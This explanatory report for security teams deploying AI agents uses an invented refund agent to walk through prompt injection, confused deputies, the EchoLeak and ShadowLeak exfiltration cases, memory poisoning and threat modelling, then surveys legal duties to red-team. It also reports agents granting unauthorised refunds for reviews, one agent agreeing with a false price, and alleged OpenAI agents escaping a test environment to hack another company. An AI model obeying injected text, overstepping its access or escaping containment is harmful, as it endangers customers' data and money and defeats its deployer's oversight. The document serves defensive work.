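# Security baselines, secure-by-design templates and red teaming for organisations that deploy AI agents

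## What an AI agent is and how it can be attacked

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling tools, which are functions that read or change something outside the model, such as a database query or a payment. This means an agent can pay a refund, whereas a chatbot only answers questions about it. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer enquiries and run office workflows. The organisation that uses an agent, called its deployer, remains accountable for what the agent does.

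Official advice to deployers assigns much of the protective work to security specialists. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), suggests that security teams define baseline guardrails (the minimum controls for every agent) and secure-by-design templates (reusable designs with those controls already in place). It also assigns them threat modelling (working out who could attack what, and how) and red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its failures). Six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US ask for much the same in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026. All of these tasks require some understanding of how agents fail, including the ways in which ordinary software does not.

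### The parts of an agent

An invented retailer has a refund agent that reads the 2,000 emails customers send to the support address each day, looks up their orders, issues refunds through a payments tool and replies. Anyone with an email account can write to it. The retailer built the agent on a commercial model and so is both builder and deployer. Supervisors in its support team can give the agent instructions through an internal chat window. The agent has all eight of the parts that IMDA identifies in an agent.

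| Part | What it does | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Interprets text and decides the next step | A commercial language model |
| Instructions | Set the agent's role and limits in plain language | The refund policy |
| Memory | Keeps information for later | Notes on each customer's past complaints |
| Planning and reasoning | Breaks a task into steps | Find the order, check the policy, pay, reply |
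| Tools | Read or change other systems | Mailbox, order database, payments, outgoing email |
| Protocols | Standardise connections to tools and other agents | Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools and data |
| Controls | Restrict access, check behaviour or require human approval | At the start, only an access key for each tool |
| Logs and monitoring | Record what the agent did | A record of every email, lookup and payment |

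Agents with the same eight parts can differ a great deal in what they are able to do. IMDA separates an agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, its freedom to decide how to act within that range. The retailer could give the agent a wide action-space but little autonomy by connecting every tool, making it follow a fixed procedure and having a supervisor approve each payment. It could also limit the agent to read-only access but let it investigate complaints however it likes, which would give it a narrow action-space and a lot of autonomy. When assessing risk, IMDA counts the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that make a failure more severe, and autonomy among those that make one more likely. The refund agent starts out with a good deal of both, because it can move money and no human sees a refund before it goes out.

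### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model receives everything as one stream of text: the retailer's policy, the customer's email, the order record and its own notes. It repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from that stream. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares this with SQL injection, an older weakness in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which pass the typed text to the database separately so the database never interprets it as a command. A language model has no separate place to put the customer's email, so David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

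Developers use tags to mark which text comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and the model is supposed to treat tool output as information, not as commands. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how these tags affect a model's internal activations. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations produced by identical passages under different tags, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening. In one open model, passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as user text. The model was identifying the passages by their wording, and the tags made little difference. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak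 data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

Models do not act on every command they read. In another of the paper's experiments, plain injections succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model except one small one, and those models all date from 2025. But Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance largely to models recognising familiar attacks, which gives little protection against unfamiliar ones.

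Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker addresses the model, which at the retailer would require access to the supervisors' chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in content the agent reads, which at the retailer could be any of the 2,000 emails. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

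Criminals have started to try prompt injection on AI assistants that read email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign, analysed by the email-security company Barracuda, in which a single message carried a lure for the human reader and invisible instructions for the AI assistant that summarised the inbox. Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task changing a supplier's payment details. The company did not disclose how widespread the campaign was, so the report is evidence that attackers use this method but not of how often it works.

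### The confused deputy

The harm an injected instruction can do is limited by the authority of the agent that acts on it. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. For example, an attacker who cannot log in to the retailer's payments system can still send a message to the refund agent, which has access to that system.

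Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack* reports the pattern in two working agents, where it was found during a month-long red-team exercise. Employees reached both agents through the workplace chat program Slack, and the agents carried out requests with the broad permissions of their own service accounts instead of those of the person asking.

A confused deputy does not require prompt injection either. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes how the researcher Inti De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in rewards for finding flaws in customer-service chatbots. Some of them would send a phishing message from the company's real support address to a target the researcher chose, because the feature that emails a chat transcript did not properly check who had asked for it. Heaton points out that a chatbot with no injection problem can still be misused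 if its actions lack such a check.

Engineers can repair a confused deputy in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends designing around the weakness. One rule he passes on is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule is hard to apply to the refund agent. A stranger who writes to the support address has no right to issue refunds, so a model reading the stranger's email should not have access to the payments tool, but the agent's purpose is to pay refunds in response to emails. The retailer therefore has to add a check that does not rely on the model's judgement before a refund is paid.

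### EchoLeak

The best-documented case of indirect injection in a widely used product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The start-up Aim Security found it in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions that read like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the email's instructions. It put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's program send them to an outside server as soon as the answer appeared.

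Because that request was automatic, nobody had to click anything, although the employee did have to be using Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also began with an email but leaked data only if the user clicked a link. That flaw was found in February 2024 and fixed in July.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's working context. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* page lists the chat history, preloaded names and whatever Copilot had fetched from the organisation's data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes those data as including the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. Copilot's permissions limited it to what the employee could see, but that still left a lot of data open to an attacker.

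Researchers achieved all of this in tests. Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025) reports Microsoft's statement that the flaw had affected no customers, and the official vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists no known exploitation. The record includes two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. The scores differ partly because Microsoft judged that the flaw's effects spread beyond the component at fault, while the database's analysts did not.

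Microsoft took five months to repair the flaw, which it did on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that a first fix in April was not enough because Microsoft found further problems in May, and that the company needed time to teach the right teams about a new kind of vulnerability. The repair removed this particular chain of steps, but Gruss says the underlying fault is that agents handle trusted and untrusted text together. He expects a lasting fix to require redesigning the models or the applications around them. Aim sells protection against such attacks and so benefits if the problem is seen as widespread, but a similar flaw was found within months. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, reported by researchers in June 2025, in which an email could make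 ChatGPT's research agent search a Gmail inbox and send out what it found. The request left from the service's own servers, so the victim's company might have seen no trace of it.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says this kind of theft is possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out. The refund agent has all three in its order database, its inbox and its replies. The researcher Sharbat demonstrated an attack even closer to the retailer's situation. In SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say*, he describes how an agent modelled on a real company's customer-service bot emailed him the contents of its customer database after he sent it ordinary-looking customer enquiries. He observed that such agents often filter what comes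 in and what goes out, but "there's no filter between the LLM and its tools." *Pwn the Enterprise*, the researchers' own account, lists the problem as fixed, in the narrow sense that the injection they used no longer works.

### Harm by other routes

Injected text can take effect long after an attacker plants it. The refund agent keeps notes on customers, and an attacker who plants a false note in its memory, for instance that a certain address has standing approval for refunds, can profit from it weeks later. *Pwn the Enterprise* includes a demonstration on ChatGPT in which a planted memory led the assistant to persuade its user to do something foolish.

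Attackers can also compromise an agent through its tools, without sending a malicious email. They can publish a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name or a similar one, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call squatting. Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. An untrusted MCP server can contain code that starts stealing the retailer's customer data the day an engineer connects it.

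Excessive permissions make every other failure worse. The six agencies describe a hypothetical support agent, much like the retailer's, to which a company adds a third-party scheduling component with broad access that nobody reviews properly. An attacker who takes over the component reaches account functions and then the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. None of these steps is unusual, and the scenario shows how one compromised agent endangers the others that trust it. Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* (2026) quotes an interviewee at the Black Hat security conference who predicts "agents getting hacked, not people", though it notes that many of the recent incidents at AI companies involved agents acting in unintended ways.

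An agent can also cause harm by malfunctioning, without any attacker. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the retailer Who Gives A Crap suspended its agent in 2026 after it wrongly confirmed to a customer that a subscription price would more than double. The price was actually rising from $66 to $69.50 for 48 rolls of toilet paper, but a typo in the company's own email had listed the new price against 24 rolls, and the agent agreed with the customer's mistaken belief. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* summarises a case closer to the running example, from a CNBC report by Barbara Booth, in which a customer-service AI granted unauthorised refunds to win positive reviews. To an accounts department, those refunds would look much like fraud. Threat modellers can start from published lists of such dangers, including the ten that OWASP (2025),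 a software-security foundation, considers most critical for agents.

### Four terms for containing the damage

Security engineers have concepts for limiting harm, whatever its cause. One is the trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The refund agent has one where a customer's email enters the model's context, and another where the model's request reaches the payments tool. The second is easier to guard because a payment request has a fixed form, with an amount and an order number, that ordinary software can check, whereas an email can contain anything.

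Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. To settle a complaint, the refund agent needs to see the order in question and refund the card that paid, but not to search the whole customer list or send money elsewhere.

A sandbox is an isolated environment where software can run without affecting other systems. The retailer can open customers' attachments in a sandbox that has no network connection and no access to the payments key. It cannot keep the live payments tool there, because that tool has to move real money, but it can test the entire agent in a sandbox with a dummy payments system.

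The blast radius is the most damage a compromised or malfunctioning agent can do with the access it has. If the refund agent's payments key can refund any order in full, the blast radius is every refundable order on the books. Limiting refunds to £100 each and one per email reduces it to £200,000 on a day with 2,000 emails. An attacker can send more emails, so only a cap on the day's total sets a true maximum. A £10,000 cap limits the day's loss to that amount, whether the cause is an injection, a look-alike tool or a bad guess by the model. These limits cover only financial loss and can't undo a disclosure, such as the agent emailing one customer's address to another.

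## How far security teams are obliged to do this work

No law in Singapore, the EU or California requires every company with an AI agent to red-team it. A contract or a financial regulator can require particular companies to do so, and general duties to keep personal data secure make skipping it risky for almost any company. These duties fall on the organisation, which decides what share to assign to its security team. A specialist who neglects that share normally answers to the employer, not to a court.

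"Obligation" can mean five things here, with very different consequences for ignoring it.

| Source | Whom it binds | What it requires | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | Nobody | Whatever the reader chooses to adopt | None directly, though a court may treat it as evidence of good practice |
| Contract | The parties | The security terms they agreed | Damages, or loss of the contract |
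| Technical standard | Organisations that adopt it, or that a contract or law holds to it | The listed controls and tests | Loss of a certificate, or whatever the contract or law provides |
| Regulator's expectation | The firms it supervises | Risk management that satisfies the supervisor | Closer supervision and demands for changes |
| Statute or court-made duty of care | Everyone within its scope | Specific duties, or reasonable care | Fines, court orders or compensation |

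### Singapore's framework and the six-agency guidance

Singapore has published model frameworks for AI governance since 2019 and added one for agents in January 2026. Organisations may adopt as much of the agent framework as they like, and it carries no penalties. IMDA released version 1.5 on 20 May, after comments from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. IMDA says the framework will need continual updating.

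The wording is also loose. IMDA presents its division of work between teams as "an illustration of how such responsibilities may be allocated", and says the key responsibilities of cybersecurity teams "can include" baselines, templates, red teaming and threat modelling. An organisation that gives this work to another team is still following the framework. PwC Singapore does so in one of IMDA's case studies, about an application that drafts reports. Its AI development unit builds the guardrails and a technology risk team advises on controls. The published list of duties does not mention red teaming. Elsewhere IMDA writes that organisations should test agents before deploying them, but this is advice because the document is voluntary.

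The six cyber agencies' guidance is more firmly worded but no more legally binding. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners "strongly recommend" that organisations fit the risks of agents into their existing security model, and they advise against ever giving an agent broad or unrestricted access. One partner, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, but this guidance is not a binding directive.

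The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The retailer's refund agent pays out money and reads customer records, so the retailer would find it hard to claim that it follows the guidance, even after a thorough red-team exercise.

The agencies also advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, because AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. Much of the binding law likewise applies to an AI agent because the agent handles personal data or supports a bank's operations, whether or not legislators had agents in mind.

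### Contracts and technical standards

A contract can make any of this advice binding. IMDA suggests that deployers use their contracts with outside suppliers to settle who is responsible for what, including security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection, and reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. The retailer, for example, might require its model supplier to give notice before changing the model. If the retailer sold its refund agent to other shops, one of them could in turn require a yearly red-team report, and failing to deliver it would breach the contract even if no law required red teaming.

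Technical standards are mostly binding only when a contract or a law requires them. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is voluntary. A company has to satisfy an auditor only if it wants the certificate.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is much harder for a retailer to avoid, because the banks that process card payments write it into their contracts. It requires a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system through its technical flaws, at least once every 12 months and after any significant change. But the test covers systems that handle card data or could affect the security of those that do, so an agent that issues refunds by order number and never sees a card number may fall outside it. Even if the agent is covered, a conventional penetration test need not include prompt injection, so the retailer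 could pass with an agent that follows instructions in any email it receives.

### What financial regulators require

Regulators expect more of banks and insurers than of retailers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Institutions should meet the expectations in Sections 3 and 4 from 7 October 2027 and those in Sections 5 and 6 by 7 October 2028. In 2027, MAS plans to ask the sector what further guidance on agents it would find useful.

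Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations as clear accountability for AI risks, management of those risks across the AI life cycle, and control of the risks from third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk. The draft that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) released for comment in November 2025 included testing and cybersecurity among the life-cycle controls, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that institutions are accountable for the AI used in their services even when another company developed or operates it, so a bank remains accountable for an agent it buys.

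Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, part of the law firm's guide to outsourcing rules, explains that ignoring guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is not a crime and does not lead to civil penalties. It can, however, worsen MAS's overall assessment of the institution's risk, and MAS may then require extra measures or changes to the institution's arrangements with suppliers. Banks therefore have a practical reason to follow the guidelines. MAS notices are legally binding, and breaching one is an offence.

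The EU has gone further and made testing a legal requirement. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since 17 January 2025, requires all but the smallest firms to test the systems that support their critical or important functions at least once a year. Firms that the authorities select must also undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers study the attackers likely to target the firm, then imitate their methods against its live systems. Member states set the penalties for breaches, and national authorities impose them.

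DORA comes closer than any other EU law to requiring red teaming by organisations that use software rather than sell it. It would cover a bank's payment agent if the agent supported a critical function and the testers included that function. The retailer is not a financial firm, so DORA does not apply to it directly. But if it sold its agent to a bank for a critical function, the bank would have to require the retailer, by contract, to cooperate in the bank's threat-led tests.

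### EU rules on AI and digital products

Three articles of the EU's AI Act bear on security work, and they bind different companies.

- Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting their vulnerabilities, including with inputs designed to make the model err. The duty falls on the system's provider, meaning the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.
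- Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.
- Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing.

Only Article 26 applies to a company that merely deploys someone else's system, and it does not require red teaming. Adversarial testing is named only in Article 55, which applies to the company that makes the model. The retailer built its own agent, so it is both the agent's provider and its deployer. If the agent were high-risk, the retailer would have to comply with both Article 15 and Article 26.

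The retailer's refund agent is almost certainly not a high-risk system under the Act. The National Law Review's summary of the high-risk uses includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but not paying refunds. If the retailer adapted the same software to screen job applicants, it would become a high-risk system, even though it would be just as vulnerable to hidden instructions as before.

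Many compliance plans now have the wrong dates for these duties because an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems embedded in products to 2 August 2028, according to the leasing-industry federation Leaseurope. Articles 15 and 26 therefore do not bind anyone yet. Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the amendment withdrew nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The maximum fine for breaching any of the three articles is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

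The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to making secure-by-design a legal requirement. Manufacturers of software and connected devices must assess the security risks of a product, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and test its security regularly. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting starts on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. The Act covers a vendor that sells agent software for customers to install, but not the retailer, which runs its agent on its own servers for its own use and sells no such product.

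### The negligence argument

Where no statute mentions red teaming, someone who suffers a loss can argue that the deployer was careless. In Singapore, California and other places with a common-law tradition, this is the law of negligence. The claimant has to show that the deployer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the courts compensate. Applied to an agent that nobody red-teamed, the argument has three premises:

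1. The harm was foreseeable.
2. The precaution was known and affordable.
3. Omitting the precaution caused the loss.

The evidence that harm from agents is foreseeable is already strong. EchoLeak showed in 2025 that an email could make an assistant leak data, and in May 2026 the six agencies described attackers reaching billing and refund functions through a support agent. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, without requiring anyone to have predicted the details. A deployer could therefore argue only weakly that nobody could have predicted a leak caused by a malicious email. The argument is stronger where an agent causes harm in a way that nobody had described before, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that unpredictable behaviour makes it difficult to assess an agent's risks fully before deployment.

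The second premise involves a comparison of costs. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

For a red-team exercise, the relevant P is the reduction in the probability of a leak from testing and fixing. Suppose the exercise and repairs would cost the retailer £20,000 and a leak £1 million. If the work cut the yearly chance of a leak from 6% to 3%, it would save an expected £30,000, and skipping it would be careless by Hand's test. If it cut the chance only to 5%, the expected saving would be £10,000, and the retailer could reasonably have declined. The obligation therefore depends on how much red teaming reduces the risk, which the retailer has no reliable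 way to know in advance.

A deployer can also object that red teaming agents is not yet normal practice. The six agencies acknowledge gaps in the security tools for agents and immature standards, and IMDA's "can include" hardly describes a settled custom. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing radio weather warnings. Most tug owners did not yet supply radios, but he held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Official guidance is not binding, but it helps the claimant by making it hard for a deployer to say that the precaution was unknown.

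Causation is the hardest premise to prove. The claimant has to show that a red team would probably have found the flaw and that the retailer would then have fixed it before the leak. Red teams try only some of the possible attacks, so they might have missed the one the attacker used. Even if they had found the flaw, it might have been impossible to fix completely because of how models process text. A claimant would often have a stronger case about a missing control, such as a check on outgoing emails or a restriction on which records the agent can open, because those controls would have limited the damage from attacks nobody had thought of. The lack of red teaming is more useful as evidence that the retailer took little care in general.

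A claimant who proves all three premises can still lose, because common-law courts are cautious about awarding damages for purely financial harm. A customer whose home address leaked may also have no measurable loss.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A public authority can avoid some of these difficulties by suing under other laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a July incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably harms or endangers the community.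 Neither requires the state to prove what a particular customer lost.

California Attorney General Bonta's allegations nevertheless resemble the negligence argument. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. On precautions, it alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with models, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims.

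OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about other labs could help OpenAI if the court asks whether the company fell below the industry's usual standard of care. It could also hurt OpenAI, because a problem that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

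Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. Barmann writes that the suit seeks monetary damages, but the complaint is titled as one for civil penalties, which punish a defendant rather than compensate its victims.

The case concerns a developer's tests of its own experimental models, so a ruling would not settle what an ordinary deployer owes its customers. The deception claim applies most easily to deployers. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances about its monitoring and secure test environments. A retailer that advertised a "regularly red-teamed" agent but had never tested it could face the same kind of claim, even if no law required the tests.

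Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed on 1 June 2026, pleads negligence as well as strict liability, misrepresentation and other grounds (PPC Land, 2026). But it concerns ChatGPT's risks to the public, so it is unlikely to produce a standard for securing agents.

### The refund agent leaks customer data

Suppose the retailer sells to customers in Singapore, the EU and California. It has never red-teamed its refund agent, and a malicious email causes the agent to send a stranger the names, home addresses and order histories of 5,000 customers. All three places require reasonable or appropriate security for personal data, and the lack of testing is evidence that the retailer's security fell short. Failing to red-team does not by itself break a rule in any of them.

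In Singapore, IMDA's framework creates no duties, so the retailer has not broken any under it. But the Personal Data Protection Act requires organisations to make reasonable security arrangements for the personal data they hold. The maximum penalty is S$1 million, or 10% of annual turnover in Singapore for organisations whose turnover there exceeds S$10 million. The regulator looks at what an organisation tested. In 2021 it fined Commeasure, the company behind the hotel-booking site RedDoorz, S$74,000 after a leak of about 5.9 million customer records. Commeasure had paid for security tests, but they did not cover the old app file that contained the exposed access key. A retailer that tested its website thoroughly but never tested its agent would be in a similar position.

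In the EU, the most relevant rule is Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation. It requires security appropriate to the risk, and the measures it lists include a process for regularly testing whether the security works. It does not prescribe red teaming, so the retailer could in principle satisfy it with other tests. The leak alone would not prove that the retailer had breached Article 32. In a December 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice decided that courts must examine whether the security measures were appropriate, and that the organisation holding the data has to prove that they were. The retailer would find that very difficult without test results for the agent. Fines for breaching Article 32 can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and customers can claim compensation for harm.

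In California, the retailer's liability depends heavily on what leaked. The state's Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses above certain size thresholds to keep personal information reasonably secure, and state authorities can seek penalties if the retailer did not. California customers can sue for fixed damages without proving a loss, but only over certain kinds of unprotected data, such as a Social Security number with a name, or an email address with its password. Names, addresses and order histories do not qualify. If the agent had also leaked email addresses and passwords, each affected California resident could have claimed $100 to $750, before inflation adjustments. If 1,000 of the 5,000 customers lived there, the total would be $100,000 to $750,000.

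California is also moving towards compulsory testing for larger companies. Regulations in force since January 2026 require businesses whose data processing poses a significant security risk to have a yearly cybersecurity audit, which covers penetration testing where applicable. The largest businesses have until April 2028 to certify their first audit.

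## Threat modelling for an agent

A threat model is a structured account of what attackers could target in a system, how they could reach it and what harm would follow. One entry for the refund agent might read: "A stranger emails the support address with instructions that make the agent look up other customers' orders and put their home addresses in its reply." An engineer can block an attack described in that much detail, and a tester can try it. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to the threats agents face, outlines the work with four questions from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job.

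Threat modelling differs from risk assessment, vulnerability scanning and red teaming. A risk assessment weighs how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, so that managers can decide what to spend money on. IMDA recommends threat modelling to make that assessment more rigorous, because it supplies specific sequences of events to weigh instead of a general heading such as "data breach". A vulnerability scan searches automatically for known flaws, such as an outdated software library. The refund agent could pass a scan even if its payments tool accepts any order number the language model supplies, because no database of known flaws would include that design choice. A red-team exercise tests whether the attacks in the threat model work, and may find others that the threat model missed.

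The method has six steps:

1. Draw the data flows.
2. Mark the trust boundaries.
3. Follow untrusted text to every tool it can influence.
4. List the threats at each crossing.
5. Rank them.
6. Give each threat a control and a test.

### Following an email through the refund agent

A data flow diagram has boxes for people, programs and data stores, and arrows for what passes between them. The refund agent's language model sits in the middle. It receives text from customers' emails, the supervisors' chat window, the order database, the agent's own notes and its tools' descriptions. It sends out order lookups, refund requests, replies to customers and new notes. The arrow for notes is easy to forget because it leads back to the agent, which may read a note weeks after writing it.

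The team then marks each place where an arrow crosses a trust boundary. Incoming emails and outgoing refund requests clearly cross one. The order database is harder to place because the retailer runs it, but customers typed some of its contents, including their names, delivery instructions and gift messages. An attacker could hide an instruction in a gift message at checkout and then send a harmless email about the order. The agent would fetch the instruction itself, from a source that looks internal. The team should therefore draw the boundary between fields that customers can write and fields that they cannot.

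To follow the untrusted text from there, IMDA suggests taint tracing, in which the analyst labels untrusted data as tainted, along with everything a program derives from it. IMDA also refers readers to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI*, which explains how to map an agent's workflows and find the points where attackers could exploit them. In ordinary software the taint often stops quickly, because most of the program never touches the data. A language model mixes everything in its context, so once a stranger's email is there, the analyst has to treat all the model's output as tainted. In the refund agent, one email can influence which orders the agent looks up, which order it refunds and for how much, who receives the reply and what it contains, and what goes into the notes. The notes carry the taint into later conversations. OWASP describes a customer-service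 system in which an attacker plants false refund policies in a memory that several agents share, and the other agents then apply them.

Tracing shows that a malicious email can taint everything the refund agent does. The taint stops where ordinary software checks a request against something the attacker could not have written, such as the delivery date or the account that placed the order. A £100 cap on refunds limits the damage but does not remove the taint, because the attacker can still choose any amount up to the cap.

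Checking only that a request is genuine does not help much either. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) analyses Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. Its cryptographic signatures protect the details of a purchase once the user or the agent has signed them, but they do not cover the catalogue entries, tool results and messages that led to the purchase. An attacker who manipulates those can obtain a validly signed payment for something the user never wanted. A refund request from the retailer's agent would likewise have the right key and format, whoever had prompted it.

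### Listing what can go wrong

At each crossing, the team writes down who could do what, by which route and with what effect. Vague entries are a common problem. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study with the automotive industry, describes a team that documented 27 threats. The researchers found none of them incorrect, but marked 15 as lacking essential information, such as an attack scenario or the weakness the attacker would use. An entry containing only the words "prompt injection" would have the same gaps.

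That team used STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose name stands for six kinds of threat. The retailer might apply them like this:

- **Spoofing:** someone forges a customer's email address.
- **Tampering:** someone alters an order record.
- **Repudiation:** nobody can prove which email led to a refund.
- **Information disclosure:** a reply contains another customer's address.
- **Denial of service:** a flood of long emails uses up the agent's computing budget.
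- **Elevation of privilege:** a stranger gains the power to issue refunds.

STRIDE is quick to learn and works at any trust boundary. But an email with injected instructions can come from its real sender and arrive unaltered, in which case it is neither spoofing nor tampering in the usual sense. It fits best under elevation of privilege, but a team will put it there only if someone already knows that an email can work as a command. OWASP similarly considers STRIDE and PASTA, another established method, to be rooted in traditional software weaknesses and in need of extension for AI.

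OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications fills much of that gap. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduce the entries and link most of them to a real incident, such as EchoLeak for the first. The examples below apply the entries to the retailer.

| Entry | In the refund agent |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An email turns the agent from settling a complaint to collecting customer records |
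| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses its refund tool, as permitted, on an order that does not qualify |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | A stranger benefits from the agent's own payments key |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An engineer connects a look-alike order-lookup tool |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Little scope, unless an attachment exploits the program that opens it |
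| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | A false note records a standing approval for refunds |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | None until the retailer adds a second agent |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One wrong price in the database produces hundreds of wrong refunds |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A supervisor approves a refund because the agent's summary sounds confident |
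| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent gives away refunds to earn good reviews |

The entries overlap. A single malicious email could involve the first three, so a team that identifies one threat for every entry may still have covered only a few attack routes. The list also doesn't show where to look in a particular system.

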